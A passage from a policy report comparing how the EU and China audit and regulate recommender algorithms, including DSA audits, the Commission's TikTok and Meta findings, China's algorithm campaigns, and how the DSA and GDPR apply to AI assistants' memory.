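Solarova and colleagues studied four reports from the first round in more detail. EY wrote the reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and the accounting firm KPMG wrote the one on TikTok. The reports came to about 180 pages and covered August 2023 to June 2024. Two of the researchers read each report in full. The team then compared how the auditors had tested duties on recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising that uses sensitive data. For each platform and type of duty, they recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusion.

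The auditors used a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, interviewing managers, and watching or repeating a procedure. These methods work well for a company's accounts, because a control that works today will probably work tomorrow unless somebody changes it. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, and its owner constantly runs experiments on it, so a successful test in March may be weak evidence of how the system works in June.

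In its audit of TikTok, KPMG could not get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its systems to determine whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the period, so it reached a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor reached a positive conclusion after reporting that users' choices influenced the recommendations, but it did not say by how much. On advertising to minors, the same auditor reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy" but gave no error rate. For Meta's apps, EY accepted the age that users had entered themselves.

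Solarova and colleagues see a worrying pattern here in which auditors who admit the limits of their tests reach negative conclusions, while unsupported claims pass. If that is right, a platform might prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions. But only KPMG's report on TikTok was openly cautious, and the other three reports came from other auditors and covered other companies. The contrast could reflect KPMG's general approach or TikTok's poor records as much as a flaw in the whole system.

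The researchers also read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential versions, which the Commission can read, may describe better tests. The researchers favor testing platforms with automated accounts, a rival method that their own institute works on and that Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. This method can show what a system does over time.

The Dutch case against Meta is a separate check on the audits. EY reported that Facebook's control was available "at any time" and directly and easily accessible, and its report on Instagram was nearly identical. The Amsterdam District Court later applied the same wording from Article 27(3) and found that several screens failed to meet it and that the apps didn't keep the user's choice. The court's findings are preliminary, and Meta may have changed some screens between the audit and the lawsuit. But the resets appeared when a user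 closed and reopened the app, so an auditor who tried this once on each platform would probably have caught them.

### The second round of audits

*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG's Dutch firm, compares 23 reports from the next round, which companies published in late 2025 on 21 platforms and two search engines. For recommender systems, the results look much better than in the first round, when 13% to 25% of opinions were negative, depending on the duty.

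| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 27(1): describe the main parameters | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Art. 27(2): give the main criteria and the reasons for their importance | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Art. 27(3): let users choose among feeds | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Art. 38: offer a non-profiled option | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

The auditors' comments are more critical than the scores. Many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight and prioritize different parameters, the information a reader would most need to understand the ranking. Several auditors also found that platforms didn't clearly explain to users their choices on personalization. No platform had internal controls good enough for auditors to rely on without also testing the system or its records directly.

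Some of the improvement is probably better paperwork. KPMG attributes the earlier negative opinions on Article 27 to insufficient controls, and a company can fix its controls and documents without making its feed easier to leave. None of the 23 reports contains a negative opinion on users' right to choose a feed, even though the Amsterdam ruling against Meta came about two months before companies published the reports.

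Other results are also a reason for caution in comparing platforms or years. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. It seems unlikely that the site became so much worse in a year. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty within the article, which may have exaggerated the change.

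An overall opinion can make a service look worse than it is. Failing one duty is generally enough for a negative overall opinion, so 19 of the 23 services got one, although only 6% of the opinions on individual duties were negative. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open. This significantly limits the audits' usefulness to the public, because regulators have the most serious doubts about these services.

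KPMG also has an interest in presenting the system as maturing, because it sells DSA audits and audited TikTok in the first round. Its counts are still useful because the underlying reports are public and others can repeat the count.

### What researchers can get, and why the EU fined X

China's registry gives outside researchers a picture of the country's AI industry. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, from the consultancy Trivium China, compiles thousands of the registry's generative AI entries into a data set that anyone can download. The data can help show which companies and cities are building the most AI, in which sectors, and how large a role the state plays. They can't show how any of the systems behaves, because the entries contain no results.

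The DSA offers researchers more useful data. With a regulator's approval, they can request internal data, which might include records of what a feed showed to different groups. Under Article 40(12), qualifying researchers can also get data already public on the platform, such as posts and view counts, without going through the regulator first.

In the second round of audits, KPMG found no negative opinions on the procedure for researchers to request internal data, but also no requests during the audited period. The positive opinions therefore concern a procedure that nobody had yet used. The detailed rules for such requests took effect only on 29 October 2025, and about half of the reports marked these duties as not applicable. Auditors could not reach a conclusion on access to public data in about a quarter of the reports.

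In December 2025, the Commission imposed the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million on three grounds. X sold its blue checkmark in a way that misled people about which accounts it had verified. Its public ad archive lacked essential information and was hard to use. X also made it hard for researchers to get public data, in part through terms of service that barred them from collecting it with automated tools.

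None of the three grounds concerned how X ranks posts, so the decision provides no evidence about whether X's algorithm is harmful or biased. It does show that the Commission will punish a company for withholding information even when it has not proved that the hidden system caused harm. These violations may also have been easier to prove than harm from ranking. Anyone can open an archive of ads and see that the advertiser's name is missing, but to show that a ranking system distorts public debate, outsiders need access to data and a good comparison.

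A reader who relied on the auditor's opinions on X's individual duties would not have expected the fine. According to KPMG, none of those opinions was negative that year, and the overall opinion was negative only because of the number of open investigations. The Commission found three violations at about the time the audit reports came out. The auditor may have held back on matters that the Commission was already investigating.

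### What regulators learn

In addition to using the audits, the Commission can send a company a formal request for information. It can ask about a particular weight, experiment or design choice, and can fine the company for a misleading answer. KPMG counted 58 of these requests up to the publication of its study. Recommender systems were the second most common subject, after the assessment and reduction of risks. Fifteen requests led to investigations, and five of those investigations had produced preliminary findings. The public usually learns what the Commission found only if a case reaches a decision or a settlement.

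The CAC can also demand data and inspect companies, and the filings it receives cover much more of the market than EU regulators see. A new video app with 100,000 users may have to register in China soon after launch. In the EU, the same app would have to publish the main parameters of its recommender system, unless a micro or small company ran it, but it wouldn't have to notify the Commission, undergo an audit or give researchers data. A national regulator might first learn about the system from a complaint.

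## What happens when regulators tell platforms to change the algorithm?

Switches and disclosures leave the main feed unchanged for everyone who doesn't use them. Since late 2024, regulators in China and the EU have also told companies to change how the feed works. The European Commission relies mainly on Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks but don't name features that platforms must remove. The CAC has run national campaigns in which companies check their own algorithms against an official list and correct the problems they find.

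### What the Commission wants TikTok and Meta to change

In 2026, the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about feed design. Each describes changes the Commission thinks the company needs to make, but none is an order.

| Date | Services | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Disable key addictive features such as infinite scroll "over time"; add effective screen-time breaks, including at night; adapt the recommender system |
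| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default; add effective screen-time breaks; make the recommender system less engagement-oriented |
| 6 November | TikTok | Stop using viewing time as a signal; rely more on users' explicit preferences; make controls easier to find and use; test the algorithm regularly |

The findings from February and July both cover autoplay, push notifications, personalized recommendations and infinite scroll, which loads new items as long as the user keeps swiping. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly "rewarding" users with new content puts them in "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission also criticized TikTok because its risk assessment ignored signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night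 and how often people open it.

Both companies already had tools for limiting screen time, and Meta had turned some of them on by default for teenagers. The Commission found these tools too easy to dismiss. It also doubted that parental controls worked, because parents need time and skill to set them up. Meta's tips and links to mental health resources, which it keeps on a separate page, also seemed insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

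Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, a law firm's analysis, interprets the February findings as a demand to redesign core features instead of relying on optional controls. That demand goes further than the non-profiled option in Article 38. Under the July demands, Instagram's infinite scroll would be off unless a user turned it on. The demand to make the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" is much vaguer, so Meta could slightly lower the weight on one kind of engagement and argue that it had complied.

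Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). Meta replied in July that the Commission had not accurately taken into account the company's "significant steps" to protect teenagers, according to a CNBC article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

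### Viewing time and stated preferences

The November findings are more specific about ranking and concern "rabbit holes", in which a feed shows someone more and more videos on one subject, such as sadness, isolation or body image. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can harm people's mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the press release at length, reports the Commission's view that the "Not Interested" button may not be enough because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of the user's choice to see less of something.

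The weighted score from the cooking-video example, with its original weights of 1, 3 and 10, shows how this can happen. A user has a 0.90 probability of watching a weight-loss video to the end, 0.02 of liking it and 0.05 of tapping "Not Interested", so the video scores 0.46. For a comedy clip, the probabilities are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01, and the score is 0.35. The weight-loss video ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to reject it. If the platform removes viewing time from the score, the results become −0.44 and 0.05, and the comedy clip ranks first.

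According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), Commission officials told journalists that they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. In their view, such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition.

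The officials concluded that TikTok's methods for diversifying the feed were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that "Not Interested" stopped working after a while. The button worked better for Kaplan and colleagues' automated accounts, though the rejected topic often came back once the accounts resumed watching it. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. The secrecy is understandable, but it means outsiders can't yet judge how common rabbit holes are or how the Commission measured them.

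TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). Bot Mutiny also quotes TikTok as saying that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's account of the "Not Interested" button. TikTok could respond to that account by publishing how much the button changes people's feeds.

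Removing viewing time from the score would not solve every problem, because people can also like or share a video without wanting more of the same. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), an article by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that people may like a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save one to examine it critically later.

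Without viewing time, the system would also have less to learn from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese short-video app whose typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. Viewing time gives the system some information about each of those videos, while most people probably like or reject only a few. If the system couldn't use it, the feed could become noticeably less relevant for people who rarely do either.

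A company could also comply with the demand and still optimize for viewing time indirectly. It might drop viewing time from the score, try different weights for likes, comments and shares, and keep whichever version holds people longest. The regular tests the Commission wants could reveal this if they measured what the whole system promotes. But the Zentrum notes that the press release doesn't specify what the tests should involve, and it suggests an independent audit with published results.

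In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that officials told journalists the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make the provision much weaker than the demand to TikTok, because a feed that gave even a small weight to a child's stated interests might comply.

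### Why the EU cases are still open

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. By 6 November 2026 it had issued five sets of preliminary findings, but no final decision that TikTok had broken the law, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. Two of the five concern feed design, and others cover researchers' access to data and the protection of minors. The advertising part of the case ended in December 2025, when TikTok made binding commitments. Euronews (2026) reports that TikTok agreed to publish the full content of its ads in an online archive.

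The Commission opened its case against Meta on 16 May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach its preliminary findings on addictive design. It is also investigating whether Facebook and Instagram lead minors into rabbit holes, but had not issued findings on this by early November 2026.

Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, and give the companies a chance to reply. The Zentrum estimates that TikTok's fine could reach about €10 billion, based on the turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. The estimate is rough because ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue.

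Meanwhile, people keep using the feeds that the Commission considers harmful. The Zentrum points out that the Commission doesn't have to wait for its investigation to end, because the DSA allows interim measures if users face a risk of serious harm. This argument is stronger for a modest change, such as making the controls easier to find, than for removing viewing time as a ranking signal. A bad ranking change could make the feed worse for millions of people, and the Commission has apparently not published a test of TikTok without that signal.

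The Commission may also face a dispute over its legal powers. *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and emphasizes their strategic and symbolic side. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures but generally lets the company choose them, so Meta could accept that it has to reduce compulsive use and still argue that the Commission can't insist on ending infinite scroll. The Commission could reply that it let Meta choose and that the measures Meta chose didn't work.

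### China's campaign of 2024–25

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other departments issued a notice on 12 November 2024 starting a three-month campaign on algorithms. The public announcement came on 24 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance*. Companies had to check and correct their own algorithms by the end of December. Officials were to verify the results by the end of January and review their effectiveness by 14 February 2025.

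The campaign covered five main problems:

- repetitive recommendations that create "information cocoons", in which people see only more of what they already like
- manipulation of rankings and trending topics
- algorithms that harm gig workers
- higher prices for some customers based on their data
- inadequate services for groups such as minors and older people

*Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, emphasized the third of these and did not present the campaign as mainly about video feeds.

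The notice came with a compliance checklist. To address information cocoons and addiction, a platform had to review whether users could choose their interests, how it managed their tags, how well its anti-addiction measures worked, and whether it protected their rights over personal data. It also could not collect too much data about users or force them to pick interest tags. Much of this builds on Articles 8 and 17 of the 2022 Provisions, but the checklist gave officials specific items to inspect. Reviewing how well anti-addiction measures work matters because a platform can easily add a time limit that everyone dismisses.

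By May 2025, platforms had announced changes to their recommendation systems, but the CAC acknowledged that some of the new features were weak. There seem to be no published figures on whether feeds became more varied or people spent less time on them. The announcements are evidence that companies responded to the campaign, but not that users were better off.

The Chinese demand is also broader than the EU's. The Commission's case is about repeated exposure to subjects such as body image, while an information cocoon can form around any subject. Someone learning the guitar may want 50 guitar videos in a row, so variety is not always an improvement. More variety could also give platforms more room for officially favored content, which Article 11 of the 2022 Provisions already requires them to display prominently.

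### The 2026 list of forbidden practices

In January 2026, the CAC issued a trial "negative list" of algorithmic practices that companies should avoid. It covers food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, e-commerce, online travel and ticketing. Local regulators then required the major platforms to inspect and correct their own systems. Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) gives the CAC's account of the results, published on 8 May.

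Companies including Meituan, JD.com, Didi and Taobao's instant shopping service had introduced 63 measures by then. Several platforms promised not to assign orders differently because of a worker's gender, age or record of taking orders. They also allowed more flexible delivery times and "largely" stopped fining couriers for late deliveries. They promised not to charge people different prices for the same thing under identical conditions because of their browsing history, purchasing power or willingness to pay.

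The changes to fines are the most concrete, because couriers can check whether they are still fined for a late delivery. The promise on pricing is much harder to check, since customers rarely know what others paid or whether the conditions were identical. Article 21 of the 2022 Provisions has forbidden unreasonable price differences since March 2022. Regulators sought a new promise four years later, which suggests that the rule had not solved the problem.

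The CAC acknowledged that some platforms had corrected only selected problems, and that some were reluctant to act before their competitors did. If one food-delivery app gives its couriers ten extra minutes per order and its rival doesn't, customers may move to the faster app. Platforms might accept the same change more readily if they all had to make it at once, so a list that covers a whole sector has an advantage over action against a single company.

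The EU has a similar problem with TikTok. Officials accept that other platforms also push people into rabbit holes, but only TikTok has received preliminary findings on this. If TikTok alone stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, some of its users might move to Instagram or YouTube.

### How a sleep reminder increased late-night use

A change meant to help users can also have the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps, which had more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the app promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. The app randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, and the researchers compared a sample of 100,000 of them with 100,000 users from the other 90%.

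The intervention was very small, changing at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user received in a day. When someone in the campaign group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder videos. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it ended after the first one appeared. About 18.5% of the campaign group got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group.

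During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the equivalent of watching for about 23 minutes instead of 20. Total use rose by 2.18%. That increase disappeared after about six weeks, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

Luo and colleagues explain this as a result of how the system learns:

1. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it had little chance to discover that interest.
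2. The bonus put a celebrity video into their feeds, and some of them responded to it.
3. The system used these responses to update its estimate of what they liked.
4. After the bonus ended, it kept recommending more of the related content, and people kept watching more.

The system could learn that someone liked watching an actor even though the actor was telling them to go to bed.

Several results fit this explanation. The campaign group's feeds shifted toward subjects such as games, anime and sports, which had been popular with fans of celebrity videos. Use of live streams, which the short-video ranking system didn't control, stayed the same. Use also stayed the same among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

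The changes in the feed were small, however. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommended videos to about 2.06%, and games from 3.92% to about 4.07%. These shifts alone seem unlikely to have raised late-night use by nearly 15%. Luo and colleagues think the system also got better at choosing videos within each category, because people became more likely to watch what it recommended. But they can't fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

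They also expected the feed to shift most for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is less certain.

This experiment shows the risk of counting only how many people receive a sleep reminder. By that measure, the campaign would have looked like a success. The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks at night, but a break that is just another video could give the algorithm more data about what keeps someone awake. Pausing the feed might avoid this, as might excluding people's responses to the reminder from the data the system uses to learn.

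Demands for more varied content could backfire in the same way. To break up an information cocoon, a platform has to show people unfamiliar subjects, and their reactions show the platform what else interests them. The resulting feed might be more varied but also harder to stop using, which a regulator that measured only variety would miss.

### Speed, safeguards and results

China has obtained promises much faster than the EU. The table separates what companies have announced from what anyone has publicly measured.

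| Action | Time taken | Changes announced | Public measurement of the effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm campaign, 2024–25 | Three months | New features and changes to recommendation systems | Apparently none |
| China's negative list, 2026 | About four months to the first reported results | 63 measures on orders, delivery times and prices | Apparently none |
| EU case on TikTok's design | Nearly 33 months to the latest findings | No redesign in response to the findings so far | None, because TikTok has not made the changes |
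| EU case on Meta's design | Almost 26 months to the findings | No redesign in response to the findings so far | None, because Meta has not made the changes |

The Chinese campaigns are fast partly because companies inspect and correct themselves before officials have to prove a violation. The CAC warns that serious violations will lead to penalties, which gives large platforms good reason to comply. But companies have no formal stage at which to reply, so a mistaken demand may be hard to challenge. The public also gets only a summary of the corrections, which doesn't identify which platforms had which problems.

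The EU's legal safeguards take time, but they probably don't explain the whole delay. The Commission took almost two years to produce its first findings on TikTok's design, and TikTok could reply to them only after that. Officials say they spent two and a half years building their investigative tools, so later cases could be quicker. The Dutch case against Meta moved much faster, although it concerned a simpler question.

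Neither approach has yet produced public evidence that a regulator's demand to redesign an algorithm made people better off. Companies are well placed to provide this evidence because they can introduce a change for some users first and compare them with the rest. Useful outcomes to measure would include late-night use and repeated exposure to harmful subjects on a video app, and couriers' hours, pay and accidents on a delivery app.

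TikTok has already used a comparison of this kind. According to a Bloomberg report described by Martin, it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from about 10% of its users. One of those users, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't prove that the missing protection caused the death, but it shows the ethical problem with withholding a safeguard to measure its effect. A regulator could limit the risk by requiring that the rollout be short and staged, that outside researchers receive the results, and that the comparison end early if the protection appears to work.

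## Which of these rules already apply to personal agents?

Lawmakers wrote the rules on switches, disclosures and audits with feeds in mind, but some of their definitions also cover assistants. China defines algorithmic recommendation broadly enough to include much of what an assistant does. The EU's DSA has a narrower definition, so coverage depends on whether the assistant is a private chat, searches the web or is part of a social network. Data-protection law applies in all three cases.

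### China's broad definition

Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions defines algorithmic recommendation by listing five types of algorithm that provide information to users. The draft translated by Toner and colleagues has the same five: generative or synthetic, personalized recommendation, ranking and selection, search filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The list ends with "other such algorithmic technologies", so it isn't exhaustive.

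An assistant can use several of these at once. Suppose a user in Shanghai asks for a restaurant, and the assistant has a note that she is vegetarian. It searches for places nearby, picks three that suit her and writes a short description of each. On a plain reading, this is algorithmic recommendation, and Articles 16 and 17 would require the company to explain how the system works and to offer a way to turn personalization off.

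Some details fit personal agents badly, however. Since Article 2 counts generating text as recommendation, a company that let users switch recommendation off under Article 17 might have to switch off the whole assistant. Article 17's other option, not targeting individual characteristics, makes more sense because the assistant could still answer without using what it remembers about the user.

Article 2 also covers only algorithms that provide information. If the assistant then books a table, the definition may not cover the booking, because it is an action, even though the same note influenced both steps. Article 24 of PIPL could fill part of this gap, because it covers automated decisions based on personal information.

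The CAC has mostly regulated chatbots through its later rules on synthetic media and generative AI, which reuse the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms. So it is fairly clear when a chatbot's provider has to file, but not whether an assistant with memory must also have the switch described in Article 17.

### Private chats under the DSA

Article 3 of the DSA, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, defines a recommender system as one "used by an online platform" to suggest or prioritize information. An online platform is a service that stores information for its users and, at their request, disseminates it to the public, which means making it available to "a potentially unlimited number of third parties".

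A private chat doesn't meet the last condition. If someone tells Claude about a back injury and asks for an exercise plan, Claude may store the injury and take it into account next week, but it doesn't publish the conversation. The DSA therefore doesn't treat the system that wrote the plan as a recommender system, however personal the plan is. Article 27 on disclosure and Article 25 on deceptive interfaces don't apply, because both impose duties on online platforms.

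*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is still a hosting service under the DSA because it keeps users' prompts. The DSA defines a hosting service as one that stores information at its users' request, and gives it much lighter duties than an online platform. The article also discusses custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular purpose and can share. These look more like a platform, because one user's creation can reach an unlimited number of strangers. But this would be a reason to regulate the sharing of custom GPTs, and it wouldn't make a private conversation public.

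### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

A personal agent that searches the web can count as an online search engine under the DSA, which defines one as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A written answer based on several websites can be such a result. Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, supports this reading because it describes chatbots that search the web and combine the results into a single output.

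On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks.

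Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and count ChatGPT as a search engine even when it answers only from its training data. They argue that a model trained on much of the internet serves the same purpose as a search engine, and that requiring a live search is too formalistic. But the definition requires a search of websites, and a model answering this way doesn't perform one. The DSA also counts people as users of a search engine only if they have seen "information indexed and presented" on its interface. The argument therefore supports changing the law better than it supports reading the current law this way.

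### Does the designation cover the whole assistant?

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare the decision to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not its private messaging.

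The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on Politico's reporting, interprets the designation more narrowly. It suggests that the DSA should now apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, worries that its strictest duties will therefore not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design.

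Article 34 of the DSA may still cover part of ChatGPT's chat function. It requires the provider of a very large search engine to assess risks from the service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat as one. Memory could count too, since the same stored details can influence both search results and ordinary conversation. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, notes that the Commission's new investigative powers extend to related systems, and that the boundary between ChatGPT's search, memory and advertising is not fixed.

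Under a narrow interpretation, the rules for ChatGPT's memory could depend, strangely, on whether it searches the web. The DSA's strictest rules could apply when ChatGPT uses a note about someone's diet to choose among restaurants it finds online, but might not when it uses the same note to write a meal plan without searching. Because ChatGPT usually decides whether to search, users may not know which rules protect them in a given conversation.

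The Commission could have avoided some of these problems by designating ChatGPT as a platform. But platforms are generally not liable for content their users upload, as long as they don't know it is illegal. The Next Web argues that treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that the model's answers were other people's content, which could have given OpenAI the same protection.

### Would ChatGPT need a non-profiled option?

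Article 38 of the DSA applies to very large search engines as well as very large platforms (Verfassungsblog, 2023). However, the DSA defines a recommender system as something that an online platform uses. Taken literally, this definition would mean that Article 38 has no effect on a service that is only a search engine. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless, so Article 38 probably does apply to at least some search results.

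It is harder to say which parts of ChatGPT the obligation would cover. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini, a law scholar at Tilburg University, writes that someone will have to clarify when a chatbot contains a recommender system. Choosing which websites to cite looks much like ranking search results, but choosing the next sentence of an answer does not, even if the model bases it on stored memories about the user. Bassini warns that the obligation could significantly affect the business model of an assistant that adapts its answers to past conversations.

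The Commission may soon face the same questions about other assistants. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies with search or recommendation features and many EU users to expect designation eventually. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, as saying the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate platforms that meet the threshold. But an assistant that only manages someone's calendar and email would not clearly fit any of the DSA's categories, however many people used it.

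### Assistants inside social networks

An assistant can also come under the DSA when it is built into a service that the DSA covers. xAI's assistant Grok is built into X, which the European Commission had already designated as a very large platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions manipulated sexual images in particular. The Commission will also examine whether X should have sent it a separate risk assessment before introducing Grok's functions.

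The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its whole service, including Grok, so the Commission didn't have to decide whether Grok was itself a platform or a search engine. A Commission source quoted by Stieffatre in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

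X has moved to a recommender system based on Grok, according to PPC Land, and the Commission is also examining the risks of that change. If a model ranks posts in the feed, Articles 27 and 38 apply to that ranking as they would to any other. They don't necessarily apply to a private conversation with the same model, though the duty to assess risks could.

It is less clear whether the rules cover assistants in messaging apps. The Commission has designated WhatsApp, but only because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting posts to followers. An assistant that answers private WhatsApp messages has a much weaker connection to Channels than Grok has to X.

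### The GDPR and an agent's memory

The GDPR doesn't depend on any of these categories. It applies to companies that handle personal data about people in the EU in order to offer them a service, whether they have 500 users or 50 million. It therefore covers an agent's memory even when the DSA doesn't. Four of its rights are especially relevant:

- Under Article 15, people can get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For an agent, this should include details the agent inferred or saved by itself, even if they don't appear on the app's memory page.
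- Under Article 16, they can have mistakes corrected. If an agent has noted that someone is divorced when she is only separated, she can require the company to change it.
- Under Article 17, they can have data erased in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs it or when they withdraw the consent it relied on.
- Under Article 21, they can object to processing that the company bases on its legitimate interests.

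China's PIPL also gives people general rights to copy, correct and delete their personal information, so a Chinese user who can't correct a tag under the 2022 Provisions may be able to correct the same mistake in an agent's memory.

The right to object depends on how the company justifies its use of memory. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear action by the user, so a company that turns memory on by default can't treat the user's silence as consent. It could instead rely on legitimate interests, or claim that it needs memory to fulfill its contract with the user. The contract claim looks weak for ChatGPT and Claude, because both still work when a user turns memory off. It would be stronger for a service whose main purpose is to remember things.

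Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data on subjects such as health, religion or sexual orientation without explicit consent or another specific exception. This is a particular problem for agents because people reveal such facts while asking for something else. Someone who asks for recipes suitable for kidney disease discloses a medical condition without clearly agreeing that the agent may remember it. Claude reduces this risk by leaving health information out of its memory unless the user opts in.

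Memory can also contain information about people who have never used the agent. If a user describes an argument with her manager, the manager has rights over any personal data that the company running the agent stores about him, though he will probably never learn that it exists. The GDPR exempts the user's purely personal activities, but not the company.

PPC Land reports that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data, which makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead authority. Another Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helps the European Commission supervise ChatGPT under the DSA, so a complaint about memory could concern both regulators.

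### Advertising based on memory

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, adopted guidelines on how the DSA and the GDPR interact. According to PPC Land, they confirm that the DSA's ban on targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data applies even where the GDPR has an exception, so a social network can't avoid the ban by getting its users' consent.

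This ban may not protect ChatGPT's users. The DSA's limits on profiling for ads are in Articles 26 and 28, which apply to online platforms, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. PPC Land nevertheless treats those limits as relevant to ChatGPT. OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in Europe in August 2026, initially choosing the ads by conversation topic, general location and type of device. If it later based ads on what ChatGPT remembers about someone's health, the GDPR would be a safer basis for a complaint than the DSA.

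### The AI Act and consumer law

The AI Act applies directly to agents but contains little about memory. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm. An agent that used a note about someone's debts to push him into a ruinous loan could break this rule, but steering him toward a slightly more expensive hotel probably wouldn't cause enough harm.

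The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The Next Web reports that enforcement began a year later, with the Commission questioning companies about their security procedures. Experts singled out risks including biological weapons, loss of control over models and autonomous hacking. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now criticizes the guidance for focusing on these risks more than on fundamental rights. The duties to assess and reduce risks fall on the model's developer, so a small company that builds an agent on someone else's model may have none of them.

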